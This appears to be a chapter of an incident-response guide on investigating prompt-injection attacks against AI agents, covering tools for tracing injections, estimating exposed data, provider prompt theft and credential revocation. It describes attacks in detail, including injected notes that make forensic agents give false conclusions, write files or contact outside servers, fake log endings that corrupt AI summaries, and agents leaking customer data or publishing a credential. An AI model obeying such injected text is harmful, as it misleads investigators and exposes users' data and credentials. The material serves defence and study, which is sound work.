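An attack may involve several tool calls mixed in with legitimate ones, which makes a long log hard to read by eye. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asks an agent to download some software and upload it to a code repository. The download page contains an injection that makes the agent also register the attacker's access key and clear its own working memory. An investigator who noticed only the cleared memory could miss the key, which would still give the attacker access.

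AgentTracer starts from a suspicious tool call that the investigator supplies and examines the log between that call and the nearest earlier user request. A language model uses the agent's recorded reasoning to infer which item led to which tool call, and the software links them in a graph.

AgentTracer then works out what the user's request allowed. For example, a request to send a report also permits finding and reading the report, but not sending it to anyone else. It marks each call whose action, target or conditions fall outside those limits, and traces the marked calls back to their origin. If they originate in outside content, AgentTracer reports that content as the source of the injection. If not, it treats the event as a possible mistake by the agent.

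Yao and colleagues tested it on 600 logs of successful attacks, mixed with records of 1,800 ordinary requests and 9,000 ordinary tool calls. It found the log line where the injection entered in 94.17% of cases. In a separate comparison on 100 attacks, it found the right line in 94%, while Codex, a general-purpose agent reading the raw logs, found it in 70% and recovered less than half of the malicious steps. Both used the same model, deepseek-v4-flash, and a stronger one might narrow the gap. Still, asking an AI assistant to read a raw log looks like a poor substitute for a structured trace.

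The 94% applies only when the investigator already has the right suspicious tool call and the agent recorded its reasoning. In another set of 100 attacks, accuracy fell from 91% to 74% when the researchers linked calls by time order instead of by reasoning. Customers of a hosted assistant may not have access to its reasoning records. AgentTracer doesn't cover attacks without a tool call, such as EchoLeak.

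### Working forward to other sessions

Once investigators know which document carried the instruction, they need to find every other session that read it. If the application logged the identifiers of retrieved documents, investigators can simply search the logs for that document's identifier. If it didn't, they can search stored prompts for a distinctive phrase from the injected text.

The phrase search is still worth doing because the same text may exist under several identifiers. A forwarded email, a second upload and a passage in the search index can each have a different identifier. The attacker may also have sent reworded versions to other employees, so the sender, the site and the destination address are useful search terms.

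Investigators should then check what happened in each of those sessions after the model read the text. Some will show the same outbound request. Others may show no request, either because the model didn't follow the instruction or because the data left by a route the log doesn't cover. If a session shows no visible leak, investigators should check its raw output for links and images before ruling it out and moving on to count the exposed records.

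If a session wrote the instruction into memory or a shared file, the search has to continue from the new copy. Every later session that read that copy belongs on the list, even if it never opened the original document. If a backward trace ends at a memory entry, the investigator must find the earlier session that created it. Yao and colleagues tried AgentTracer on 45 such cases and found the entry point in more than 85%, but consider the sample too small for a general conclusion.

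### Finding the injected words inside a document

A suspect document that is long or has many contributors, such as a page of customer reviews or a support ticket with 50 comments, may contain one hostile passage. Investigators who find that passage may be able to identify the account that posted it, and they can search for the same wording elsewhere.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptLocate*, developed a method for this that works in three steps.

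The software first divides the text into short passages. It represents each word as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then starts a new passage after each sentence and wherever the lists for two adjacent words differ enough. Splitting by sentence alone would fail when an attacker puts an instruction in the middle of a genuine sentence.

The software then looks for passages that contain an instruction, using a detector built on a language model. The detector tells the model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the model's answer lacks the key, something in the text has probably diverted it. Because an instruction may be spread over several passages, the software tests them in groups. If there were eight passages and the instruction became recognisable in the fifth, the software would find nothing in passages 1 to 4, then get an alarm from 1 to 6 and another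 from 1 to 5, identifying the fifth passage in three tests. It then removes that passage and repeats the search until the remaining text raises no alarm.

The last step looks for injected data, meaning material that the attacker supplied for the instruction to work on. An injected request to choose between two sentences, for example, would include the sentences. The detector tends to miss them because they aren't instructions. PromptLocate therefore examines the passages after each instruction it has found and calculates a score:

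score = log P(later text | earlier clean text) − log P(later text | earlier clean text + suspect passages)

P is the probability that a small language model assigns to the later text, with the application's original instruction also in its input. A positive score means the suspect passages make the later text harder to predict, which suggests they don't belong. The software marks the shortest run of passages that has a positive score and whose removal leaves text that passes the detector. If it finds no such run, it marks the whole stretch, so it may remove some genuine text.

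Jia and colleagues ran a forensic test with Amazon reviews of 30 products. For each product, they mixed seven genuine reviews with three planted ones, and split a single injection across those three to make an AI summarizer describe the product as poor quality. Each review was already a natural passage, so the test skipped the first step of splitting the text into passages.

Against two attack techniques, PromptLocate missed 2% and 4% of the planted reviews and wrongly flagged no more than 1% of the genuine ones. A standard detector applied to one review at a time missed 69% and 82% of the planted reviews. This is a strong result for tracing an injection to the accounts that posted it, but the attacker wanted to skew a summary, not steal data.

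A test on AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces for AI agents, is closer to data theft from an office assistant. In that test, PromptLocate found between 73% and 96% of the injected words, depending on the setting, and did worst on simulated Slack messages.

Removing the marked passages leaves text the application can use again. In a spam-detection task, accuracy was 0.89 on clean text, 0.45 with an injection and 0.76 after cleaning. Cleaning restored at least 85% of the original performance in most tasks, but only about 80% in the Slack setting. Some injected words can remain and mislead the model, so for most incidents it is safer to remove the whole email or review. Either way, investigators need the untouched original as evidence.

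PromptLocate is meant for text that someone already suspects. It took about 11 seconds per sample on a modest graphics processor, and longer for longer texts, so it suits a shortlist of documents better than a whole mailbox. It also can't reliably find a false statement that contains no instruction.

### Finding the way in through the code

Investigators may know that a poisoned document reached the model without knowing which part of the application let it in. Developers need that information to add a check in the right place. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) defines the compromise entry point as the function call whose result first brought the malicious content into the application, and identifies it by function name, file and line number.

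A trajectory log usually doesn't include the line of code where the injected text entered the program. It records steps such as "started research" or "opened this page", and one step can correspond to many function calls.

Cai and colleagues illustrate the gap with GPT-Researcher, an open-source application that writes research reports. A user complains that a report contains false information. The analyst considers three causes: the model made it up, someone tampered with a web page, or someone planted a document in the knowledge base. The analyst can rule out the first two from the log alone.

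That leaves the knowledge base, but the log doesn't show which function read from it. The source code contains 1,895 calls that could have brought in outside content. The analyst can exclude some parts of the program by matching log messages to the code that printed them, but 1,518 calls remain. The correct one is hard to recognise because the line just reads "load", and the analyst has to trace several other pieces of code to learn that it loads a knowledge-base document. Tracing every call this way would take hours.

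ORIGIN, the researchers' tool, connects the two levels. It builds a graph with two layers. The lower layer contains the program's variables and shows how data can pass from one to another, starting from the result of every outside function call. The upper layer contains the program's functions, grouped by what they do for the agent:

- receiving outside input;
- planning and acting;
- recalling stored material;
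- assembling the prompt.

A further group holds functions whose purpose ORIGIN can't determine. Links between the layers connect each function to its variables.

To sort the functions, ORIGIN needs the application's developers to label those that directly read or write an outside source, such as a website, or an internal one, such as the agent's memory. These made up between 2.4% and 8.9% of the functions in the applications tested. Fixed rules then spread the labels along the paths that data can take. For example, a function that only reads outside sources goes into the group for receiving input, while one that uses internal storage goes into the group for recalling.

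An analyst can then query the graph by what the agent did instead of by individual variables. In the GPT-Researcher case, the first query searched for paths on which stored material flows into the prompt and material from the prompt flows into an action. This cut the variables to inspect from 7,284 to 2,213. The analyst looked through the functions in that part of the graph, picked a likely start and end point, and ran a second query between them, which returned four paths. These led to the call that loaded the poisoned document.

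In all eight attack incidents, across five applications, the analyst ended up with a single candidate, and it was correct. Five incidents took two queries, and the other three, which involved two-phase attacks, took four. In one of these three, an attacker's chat message entered the memory of Quivr, a conversational assistant, and another conversation later retrieved it. Both paths went through the same chat-history table, and the analyst traced them back to the function that receives chat messages.

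The researchers also tested whether three existing code-analysis tools could confirm the path when given the correct start and end points. Two failed in all eight incidents, and the third succeeded in one, under a looser test.

ORIGIN finds the function call that loaded the injected text, which isn't always enough to find the text itself. If the application logged what the call loaded, the analyst can name the poisoned file. If not, ORIGIN shows developers where to add a log entry, which will help with the next incident but may leave this one unsolved. The tool also requires source code, so customers can't use it to investigate a closed product such as Copilot.

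Cai and colleagues exclude agents such as OpenClaw, in which the model's output determines the next step, because ORIGIN relies on the source code to show how data can move, and in these agents that is settled only at run time. One of the five applications, the programming agent SWE-agent, has a loop in which the model's output determines the next tool. ORIGIN still worked there because the injection entered before the loop and caused harm after it. AgentTracer is a better fit for agents outside ORIGIN's scope because it follows the recorded reasoning.

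### When the evidence misleads the investigator's AI

Investigators may want to use AI to search the many logs and documents they have collected, even though the injected text could mislead that AI too.

Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, tested this with the forensic program Autopsy. They built simulated disks containing made-up evidence, planted plain text notes on them, and connected Autopsy to an AI agent running on the investigator's own computer. They demonstrated three attacks:

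- **Changing a conclusion.** The disk contained two photographs of rhinoceroses and a note claiming that they showed a triceratops. When the researchers asked whether any pictures were classified as rhinos, the agent answered no and cited the note. It had no way to view the photographs themselves.
- **Writing a file.** A note told the agent to record that the disk was faulty and its data unreliable. The agent searched for a folder it could write to and saved the false warning on the investigator's computer.
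- **Contacting an outside server.** A note told the agent to open a web address before reporting its results. The agent's recorded reasoning raised the possibility of an attack, but it opened the address anyway.

In a real case, that last request could alert the attacker to the investigation. It could also cause a second leak if the agent added case material to the address.

All three attacks worked on two versions of Google's Gemma 4 model. The attack that changed the conclusion also worked on a Ministral model, and the other two attacks worked on a Qwen model and on gpt-oss-20b. These were all small models running locally. Each reported demonstration was a single run, so the study doesn't show how often such attacks succeed. The attacks often failed because the agent never opened the note, and larger models were less likely to comply. The file and network attacks also worked only if the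 investigator had given the agent those abilities.

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured how often prompt injection succeeded against AI analysts that read security logs. An attacker can write into such logs by sending traffic, because they record web addresses, attempted usernames and other text that the sender chooses. The researchers planted instructions in synthetic attack records and gave the records to gpt-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model.

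Summaries were the most vulnerable. Text imitating the end of the log, followed by a false verdict, corrupted 96% of summaries when the model had no protection and 38% when it had to answer in a fixed format. Most corrupted summaries omitted the attack or played it down, which a reviewer would find harder to notice than an outright claim that it was harmless. A direct order to ignore previous instructions never made the model classify an attack as harmless. The exact rates may not apply to current models, but they are a reason to test an AI analyst with more than the obvious phrases.

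The Coalition for Secure AI recommends isolating AI forensic tools, which would block the outside request but not the false conclusion. To address the false conclusion, Breitinger and colleagues suggest giving the agent access to the original evidence. When they let the agent view the photographs, one of the two models they tried rejected the note. They advise treating a model's output as "a hypothesis to verify rather than a finding to report".

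Investigators can first run ordinary text searches for the destination address and document identifiers, since planted instructions can't change how those searches work. They can then use AI to suggest connections, and check each one against the raw records. The same caution applies to AgentTracer, because its language model analyses logs that contain the attacker's text.

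## Working out which data was exposed

Once investigators have listed the sessions that read the injected text, they can work out what the attacker may have obtained. They rarely see a copy of the stolen data, so they have to estimate from the application's records. Gaps in those records make the estimate wider.

### Three nested sets of data

An estimate needs to keep three sets of data apart:

- **Reachable data** is everything the application could have opened during the affected sessions.
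- **Context data** is everything that entered the context of one of those sessions.
- **Exfiltrated data** is everything that left for a place the attacker could read.

The data sent to the attacker is normally a subset of the data the assistant loaded, which is a subset of the data it could open. An office assistant might be able to open 200,000 files, load passages from 12 of them to answer a question, and send one paragraph to the attacker. It is safe to treat only that paragraph as stolen if the records show that nothing else left. Treating all 200,000 files as stolen would cause needless alarm.

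| Set | Records that establish it | What to assume if they are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable data | Permissions and connectors on the day of the incident; the account the application used | Every source the organisation ever connected was reachable |
| Context data | Stored prompts, identifiers of retrieved documents, tool results | Any reachable data may have entered the context |
| Exfiltrated data | Egress log, raw model output, sent mail, anything the agent wrote | Any context data may have left |

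When a log is missing, investigators have to go back to the wider set because they can't rule anything out. A complete egress log with no unexplained transfer gives them good reason to think the session's data stayed inside. A search for the attacker's address returns nothing in either case, so investigators should check that the log contains ordinary traffic from the same minutes before they rely on an empty result.

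Responders also need to know what permissions the assistant had at the time of the theft. They may have cut its access during containment, in which case its current settings understate how much data it could reach.

NEAR AI, a company that hosts AI models, sorted its data in a similar way after an intrusion in November 2026. The intruder exploited a flaw in the software that runs the models rather than using prompt injection. According to the company's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the intruder downloaded account details for about 100 users and retrieved the chat history, settings and logs of 18 agents. The intruder could also have observed requests that one server was processing on November 8. NEAR AI found "no indication" of access to stored conversations or uploaded files in its Private Chat product, but this doesn't establish that nobody opened them, since the logs might not have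 shown such access.

### An example with numbers

Suppose a company's support assistant can search 40,000 customer tickets and fetches at most eight per session. On March 3, 2026, an attacker submits a ticket containing a prompt injection. The security team finds the ticket at 9 a.m. on March 10, and the retrieval log shows that the assistant had read it in 60 sessions by then.

The reachable data is all 40,000 tickets. The context data is at most 60 × 8 = 480 ticket retrievals. The number of different tickets may be much lower, because a ticket about a common fault could be retrieved in many sessions. If the injected ticket took one of the eight places each time, at most 60 × 7 = 420 retrievals were of genuine tickets.

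The team then checks the egress log for each session:

| Egress log | Sessions | Most ticket retrievals that could have left |
|---|---|---|
| Shows a transfer to the attacker's address | 22 | 22 × 8 = 176 |
| Missing | 5 | 5 × 8 = 40 |
| Complete, with no such transfer | 33 | 0 |
| Total | 60 | 216 |

Counting the five sessions without logs as leaks gives an upper limit of 27 × 8 = 216 tickets. The true number could be far smaller. A log entry may show that a transfer took place without showing which of the eight tickets it contained. If the log includes the full web address or message, the team may be able to decode it and identify the tickets. The size of the request can also help, since 300 characters can't hold eight long tickets, although they could hold a password from each.

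None of these figures shows how many people were affected, because one ticket may name several people and one customer may have written several tickets. The team has to list the tickets by identifier, remove duplicates and read them to find out whose data they contain.

Without egress logs, the upper bound would return to 480. If the retrieval log were missing too, the team wouldn't know which sessions had read the injected ticket and would have to count every session since March 3. With 1,500 sessions that week, the upper bound would be 12,000 retrievals. If the team couldn't confirm that the limit of eight retrievals per session applied, it would have to treat all 40,000 tickets as possibly exposed.

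The period ends when somebody removes the ticket from the search index, because the assistant could keep reading it until then. The team found the ticket at 9 a.m., but if it stayed in the index until 11 a.m., the sessions from those two hours also belong in the count. Logs from different systems may use different time zones, which can wrongly add or drop sessions at either end of the period.

### Where the upper limit fails

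The limit of 216 holds only if each session fetched no more than eight tickets. An agent that runs its own searches can easily exceed that. If the limit applies to each search and the injected ticket makes the agent search ten times, one session could load 80 tickets, and 27 sessions could load 2,160. A long conversation can also exceed eight tickets, without any action by the attacker, if the application fetches eight new tickets for every question. Investigators should therefore count the results in the trajectory log instead of multiplying the number of sessions by the documented limit.

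There may also be more than 60 affected sessions, because any later session that picked up the instruction from the assistant's memory counts as affected.

The 33 sessions look clean only in the traffic that the egress log covers. Before counting them as having exposed no data, the team needs to rule out leaks through routes that a server's log misses, such as images, public replies, and requests through a trusted forwarding service, as in EchoLeak.

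When an agent runs a script, the stolen data may include files that were never in the model's context. The script may upload a whole folder and the model might receive only a message that it had finished, so the stored prompt would contain none of the stolen text. Investigators would need the sandbox's file and network logs to work out what was taken. Without those logs, they would have to treat everything the script could reach as exposed.

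Other details can lower the limit. Many applications retrieve passages instead of whole documents, so a ticket on the list may have contributed only two sentences to the context. Investigators can also exclude any ticket that entered the context after the session's last outbound transfer.

### Data that is easy to miss

Investigators who list only the retrieved documents will miss much of what the model had in its context. The system prompt may contain internal rules, the names of other systems and sometimes an access key. The context may also include earlier messages and memory entries, so an injection that arrives at noon may expose a salary list that an employee pasted at 10 a.m.

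Tool results often contain more data than the assistant's answer. For example, a customer asks when a parcel will arrive. The order lookup returns the customer's name, address, phone number and past purchases, but the assistant's answer gives only the delivery date. The attacker could have received the full record even though a reviewer reading the chat would see only that date.

Stolen text may not look like the original. Investigators can decode long strings in outbound requests like CoSnitch's, but summaries and translations are harder to find. If the model turns a medical letter into "employee has epilepsy, wants it kept quiet", no sentence from the letter appears in the transfer, and a tool that looks for copied passages or card numbers won't raise an alert. Investigators have to compare the meaning of the outgoing text with the documents in the model's context.

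Documents also contain secrets that nobody meant to store there. Customers put passwords in support tickets, and engineers paste API keys into comments when they ask for help. In the support example, the team could quickly scan all 480 retrievals for keys and passwords and start replacing any it found before it knew which had left the system. Logs need the same scan. NEAR AI found two customers' API keys in the logs the intruder had retrieved, and revoked them.

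### Reads that the audit log leaves out

Investigators often rely on audit logs, which record who opened what, to establish which data was in the model's context. In August 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security firm Pistachio, reported a gap in the audit log for Microsoft 365 Copilot. The log normally identified a file that Copilot summarized, but Korman found that it didn't if the user asked Copilot to leave the link to the file out of its answer.

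Microsoft fixed the fault on its own servers that month. It told Korman that it wouldn't issue a CVE, the usual public identifier for a flaw, because customers didn't need to take any action. Korman objected that customers would then not learn that their existing logs were incomplete. This is a strong objection for incident response, because the fix doesn't restore what is missing from old logs. An organisation that reviewed a suspected leak from before the fix may have cleared files that Copilot had read.

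Korman triggered the gap with an ordinary request, but an injected instruction to omit links might well have worked too. The EchoLeak email already contained an instruction never to refer to the email itself.

An audit log entry is good evidence that the assistant read a file, but a missing entry is much weaker evidence that it didn't. An assistant can retrieve a passage from a search index without opening the original file, so the file store's own log may not record the access. Stored prompts are better evidence if the organisation has them.

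Investigators can test whether the log is complete by having the assistant retrieve a harmless file in several ways, including a direct request, a request for a summary without links, and a general question that the file happens to answer. If any of these leaves no entry, they should treat the log as incomplete and widen the set of data they consider exposed. Even if every request is logged, the log from the time of the incident may be incomplete, because the supplier may have changed how logging works since then.

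### Which personal data agents gave away in tests

An injected instruction may request a password, an address and an account balance, but the model won't necessarily send all of them. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei et al., 2025) measured the difference between the data requested and the data sent in AgentDojo's simulated bank.

The researchers had six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carry out 16 ordinary banking tasks for a fictional customer. During each task, the agent came across an injected instruction to email some of the customer's details to an attacker. The instruction had four versions, each covering different details. They counted an attack as successful if any sensitive detail leaked, and counted leaked passwords separately.

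| Details the attacker requested | What the models leaked |
|---|---|
| Balance and address | The most effective version: it succeeded in 93% of tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 55% on Llama-4 |
| Password only | Nothing from five of the six models; Llama-4 was the exception |
| Password and one other detail | Passwords from GPT-3.5 Turbo in 18.75% of tests and from Llama-4 in 12.5%; none from the other four |
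| Password and two other details | Passwords from four of the six models in at least some tests |

Across all four versions, most models leaked data in about 20% of tests, and Llama-4 did so in 40%. The researchers think safety training made the models cautious about passwords, but that caution didn't extend to the customer's other details. Some models refused to send the password but gave the balance and city in the same answer. A responder who sees such a refusal in a transcript should therefore still check the rest of it for exposed data.

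Alizadeh and colleagues then added 32 tasks and tested GPT-4o on all 48. Attacks succeeded in about 15% of tests. Tasks that involved account information, login details or security alerts leaked data more often than payment tasks did, probably because looking up data for a customer resembles looking it up for an attacker. Investigators with many sessions to review could reasonably start with those that involved looking up account data.

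All six models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents. Responders also can't safely use the pattern to rule out stolen passwords. In Varonis' 2026 test of CoSnitch, Copilot Personal disclosed a password from an email. One demonstration can't show how often that happens, but it justifies treating every password in an affected context as stolen until the logs show otherwise.

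### Copies held by model providers and resellers

An application often sends its context to another company, called an inference provider, which runs the model and returns the answer. The request may go through a reseller or a router such as OpenRouter, which passes requests to a pool of providers. Every company on the route can read the whole prompt and answer. An attacker could steal a copy from any of them, and the organisation's own egress log wouldn't show the theft.

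Dragos, an industrial security company, tested whether this was happening. Its chief research officer published the results on November 19 in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026). Between July and November, the team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained unique links and canary tokens, including keys to empty Amazon Web Services (AWS) accounts. When somebody used one of these, Dragos could tell which prompt they had read, which model and router it had gone to, and which privacy setting it had.

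KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains how Dragos also traced the route each request took. The requests included the address of an image on a Dragos server, and any system that fetched the image revealed its own network address and the time. Dragos also sent slightly faulty requests. Each router wrapped the next system's error message in its own, which exposed the chain. Of about 2,000 routes, several hundred included a system that Dragos couldn't identify.

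Dragos found signs of theft at three providers, none of which had known about it. The earliest breach began in mid-July. In the largest, an attacker took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. Those requests contained about 200 AWS keys. The provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model ran, so Dragos thinks the attacker copied traffic as it arrived. The attacker tested some keys within hours, looked for more secrets in the accounts and tried to create new users to keep access.

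The other two breaches included requests sent under Zero Data Retention, a setting under which the provider isn't supposed to store prompts after processing them. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Moore as saying that "a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside". Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers also copied real customers' requests, which the providers handled alongside the planted ones.

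Sellers on a marketplace for AI services collected prompts without a break-in by offering the lowest prices and logging the requests they received. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes one person on a home connection in France who took passwords from two prompts, typed login attempts by hand and tested several planted keys. One of those keys had reached the marketplace through a router that forwarded some of its traffic there without telling customers.

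Dragos also found that a Chinese AI lab had fetched the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. For requests with Zero Data Retention or a "no data collection" setting, the share was about two thirds. The lab also fetched links from requests sent to US companies that host its models. Dragos's post did not name the lab, but The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Dragos later identified it as MiniMax.

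### How the providers replied

OpenRouter announced on November 22 in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had dropped three providers and notified all potentially affected customers. It also withdrew Zero Data Retention status from 125 endpoints (each is one provider's access point for one model), some of them as a precaution. The tests showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. OpenRouter didn't name the three providers it dropped, and neither it nor Dragos has said whether they are the three with breaches.

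According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), MiniMax replied on November 24 that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and opened some of them automatically. The company has switched this off on the routes it has confirmed and deleted the stored links. It found no sign that prompts or answers had reached third parties.

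One of Dragos's observations is hard to explain by automatic checks alone. Twenty-four days after the team sent a prompt containing a secret link, somebody posted the link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and people opened it from six devices in Beijing and Shanghai within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so it concluded that the person who posted it had a stored copy of the full prompt. If the provider was MiniMax, the security logs, which contained links, could also explain the post. Either way, a person had access to a link from a customer's prompt, and some private links open a document for anyone who has them.

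Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, was more cautious and told customers who had used three of those models to treat any secret they had sent as exposed. It also told them to check their prompts and the models' outputs for keys, passwords and private links.

Another provider, Together AI, disclosed in *Security event* a leak of some of the prompts that customers sent in June and July 2026. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company had saved samples of customers' prompts for software testing in a private repository at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. One of its AI coding agents then published a credential for that repository, and an intruder downloaded the samples, which included five of the researchers' planted credentials. A customer who asked only about Together AI's request logs might never have learned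 of this copy.

Like its customers, an application's supplier can have data exposed by a breach at another company. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that a breach at the model host Fireworks AI exposed some chats from Notion's AI assistant. An organisation may therefore need to ask its supplier which other companies process its prompts.

### What the Dragos results mean for an investigation

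Dragos could detect only thieves who used the bait keys or links. Anyone who just copied the prompts would have gone unnoticed, so the count of three breached providers is a minimum. The results can't show what share of real prompts leaked, or how many customers the breaches affected. A fetched link is weaker evidence than a used key, because a security scanner may open links automatically. Dragos inferred from the pattern of stolen keys that the attacker in the largest breach copied requests as they arrived, but KBY Technologies notes that nobody has confirmed this.

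Even so, the experiment gives investigators a second explanation for the theft of a key that was in a prompt. The attacker may have obtained it from a company that handled the prompt rather than through an injection. An injection should leave hostile text in the context and usually an unexplained transfer, while a theft from such a company may leave neither. Planting a different canary token in each source and each route, as Dragos did, makes the two easier to tell apart in later incidents.

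Investigators should find out which companies handled the affected sessions, whether any of them logged or forwarded the requests, and how long they kept copies. They can't answer these questions from a Zero Data Retention setting in the contract. In the support example, all 480 ticket retrievals would have gone to the company running the model, including those from the 33 sessions with clean egress logs. If that company later disclosed a breach covering March 3 to 10, the team would have to add every session the company handled in that period to the scope, including those that hadn't read the injected ticket.

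## Revoking and replacing stolen credentials

An organisation can make a stolen credential useless by revoking it, though it can't get stolen records back. It has to act fast, because an attacker with a working key no longer needs the injection. The attacker can keep using the key from another computer even after the organisation blocks the assistant's outbound traffic or removes the hostile email.

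Responders can overlook a credential or wrongly believe they have revoked one. Both mistakes gave attackers extra days or weeks during incidents in 2025 and 2026.

### Listing the credentials at risk

The review of exposed data will have turned up some passwords and keys, but an application also relies on credentials that never appear in its context. A full list covers:

- credentials in the context, such as a key that a customer pasted into a ticket or a password in the system prompt;
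- credentials the agent's process could read, if the agent can run code or open files on its machine;
- credentials its tools used, such as the token that connects the assistant to a mailbox;
- credentials an attacker could obtain with any of the others.

Suppose a company's support assistant can run scripts. One of the tickets it read contains a customer's API key. The server's environment variables, which are settings the operating system passes to a program, include a database password. The mailbox connector has its own token. The database also stores a key for the service that sends the company's newsletters. The newsletter key isn't in any prompt or on any machine the assistant used, but anyone with the database password could read it. Responders therefore have to check which other credentials can be reached with each one on their list, and repeat the check for each credential they add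 until they find nothing new.

A text search is a good way to start looking for credentials in the context. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, suggest searching for "AKIA", which marks the identifier of a long-term AWS key, for words such as "password" and "secret", and for the addresses of the organisation's login pages. They also recommend scanners such as TruffleHog, which attackers also use to find credentials. A scanner recognises known key formats and strings that look too random to be ordinary words. It will probably miss a password that someone describes in a sentence, so people should read the most sensitive documents themselves.

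Responders can easily underestimate how many credentials a process can read. In March 2026, attackers put password-stealing code into Trivy, a widely used security scanner. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), on machines that companies ran themselves, the code searched more than 50 sensitive file locations, including login files for cloud services, database passwords, command history and cryptocurrency wallets. It also queried the internal addresses from which cloud machines collect temporary credentials. On machines hosted by GitHub, it read the memory of the program that held the job's secrets. If an attacker ran code through an agent, responders should therefore list every secret the machine held, including those the agent had no reason to use.

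An injected instruction usually can't make the model reveal a tool's token, because the software around the model adds the token to each request and the model never sees it. The instruction can still make the agent misuse the tool, and in that case disabling the tool matters more than changing its token. The token is at risk if the attacker ran code on the server or broke into the supplier that stores it.

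Each entry on the list should include the service that issued the credential, what the credential allows, who can revoke it and the earliest time the attacker could have had it. Responders should check the permissions at the issuing service, because a credential may allow more access than its name suggests.

### What ends the attacker's access

Removing a credential from a document or the application's settings leaves it valid. How to end the attacker's access depends on the type of credential. An API key usually works until someone revokes it. A website uses a session cookie to recognize a browser whose user has already signed in. A service account identifies a program rather than a person, and a signing key is used to prove that software or a token came from the key's owner.

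OAuth is a standard that lets one application use another on a person's behalf without that person's password. The application presents an access token with each request, and often has a refresh token that it uses to get new access tokens.

| Credential | What ends the attacker's access | What may leave the attacker with access |
|---|---|---|
| API key | Revoking that key at the service that issued it | Deleting it from a ticket or settings file; creating a second key; on some cloud services, ignoring sessions already opened with it |
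| OAuth refresh token | Revoking it at the server that issued it | Revoking only the current access token; on some services, changing the user's password |
| OAuth access token | Revoking it, if the service checks each token with the issuer; otherwise, expiry | Revoking only the refresh token, if the access token is self-contained |
| Session cookie | Ending the session on the website's server | Clearing the cookies in the user's own browser; on some sites, changing the password |
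| Cloud service account | Revoking its long-term keys and blocking its open sessions | Doing only one of the two |
| Signing key | Making every system that relies on the key stop trusting it | Creating a new key while systems still accept the old one |

The two kinds of OAuth token behave differently because services check access tokens in different ways. Some access tokens are references, and the service checks each one it receives with the issuing server, which can cancel it at any time. Others are self-contained, so the service can check them without contacting the issuer. If the issuer cancels a self-contained token, the service may not be notified, and the token can keep working until it expires.

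*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) requires servers that follow the standard to support revocation of refresh tokens, but only recommends it for access tokens. If access tokens last an hour and a responder revokes the refresh token at 10:00, the attacker can't obtain any more access tokens, but one issued at 9:59 may work until 10:59. The scope of the breach should include anything the attacker could have read in that hour.

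Services differ in how they handle token revocation. *Token Revocation*, from the printing service ezeep, states that nobody can revoke the service's access tokens, which expire within an hour. Connect2id's *OAuth 2.0 token revocation endpoint* describes a server that responds to a request to revoke one token by cancelling all of the application's access and refresh tokens for that user. Responders need to check how each service handles revocation, preferably before an incident.

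A success code in reply to a revocation request is weak evidence that the stolen token no longer works. Under the standard, the server returns the same code whether it has revoked a token or the token was already invalid. Lodderstedt and colleagues reason that an invalid token is harmless, so the application has nothing to correct. But a responder who submits an old or mistyped token also gets the success code, while the stolen one still works. Even after a real revocation, some of the provider's servers may accept the token for a while because they haven't yet received the update.

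Cloud services also complicate revocation, because a person or program often exchanges a lasting identity for temporary credentials. In AWS, users can take on a role, which is a set of permissions, for a limited session. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* explains how an administrator can block every session that began before a chosen time. The revoke button sets this time about 30 seconds in the future to cover sessions that start while the change is spreading. Revoking sessions this way locks out everyone using the role, and they may lose unsaved work.

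The block on existing sessions doesn't affect long-term keys or sessions that begin later, so an attacker who can still take on the role can open a new session. Deleting a long-term key may also leave sessions that the attacker opened with it still active. Frichette, who writes about cloud security, therefore suggests denying the compromised user all permissions as well as deactivating the key. For staff who sign in through AWS's web portal, AWS's *Use a Deny policy to revoke active user permissions* also includes ending the portal session and disabling the person's sign-in.

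A signing key is the hardest credential to revoke because other people's systems check its signatures. If the key signs access tokens, a thief can keep making new valid ones, so cancelling them one by one doesn't stop the thief. If it signs software, withdrawing trust in the key can make genuine earlier releases fail their signature checks. The developers then have to sign those releases again with a new key and distribute that key to everyone who installs them.

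### The order of work

The order matters because a replacement key is worth stealing too.

1. Close the injection path. If the hostile document can still reach an agent with the same access, the new key may leave by the same route as the old one.

2. Revoke the old credentials. Those that can read or create other credentials come first, since an attacker could use them to get round the rest of the work. It is best to revoke related credentials together.

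3. Issue replacements. The new secrets should go somewhere that none of the old credentials can read. This is also a good time to remove permissions the application doesn't need.

4. Test that each old credential fails. A responder sends a harmless request with it, such as one asking which account it belongs to.

5. Search the provider's logs for any use of the credential since the earliest possible exposure. In the earlier support-ticket example, that is March 3, when the ticket arrived.

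The test in step 4 can mislead because a request may fail when the responders' own containment measures block the connection. They should therefore send it from a machine with normal access and check that the error message identifies the credential as invalid. If the same request worked just before the revocation, a failure afterwards is strong evidence that the revocation worked. If a service takes time to spread the change, it makes sense to repeat the test later. Responders should also record the time of each test, as they do for containment actions.

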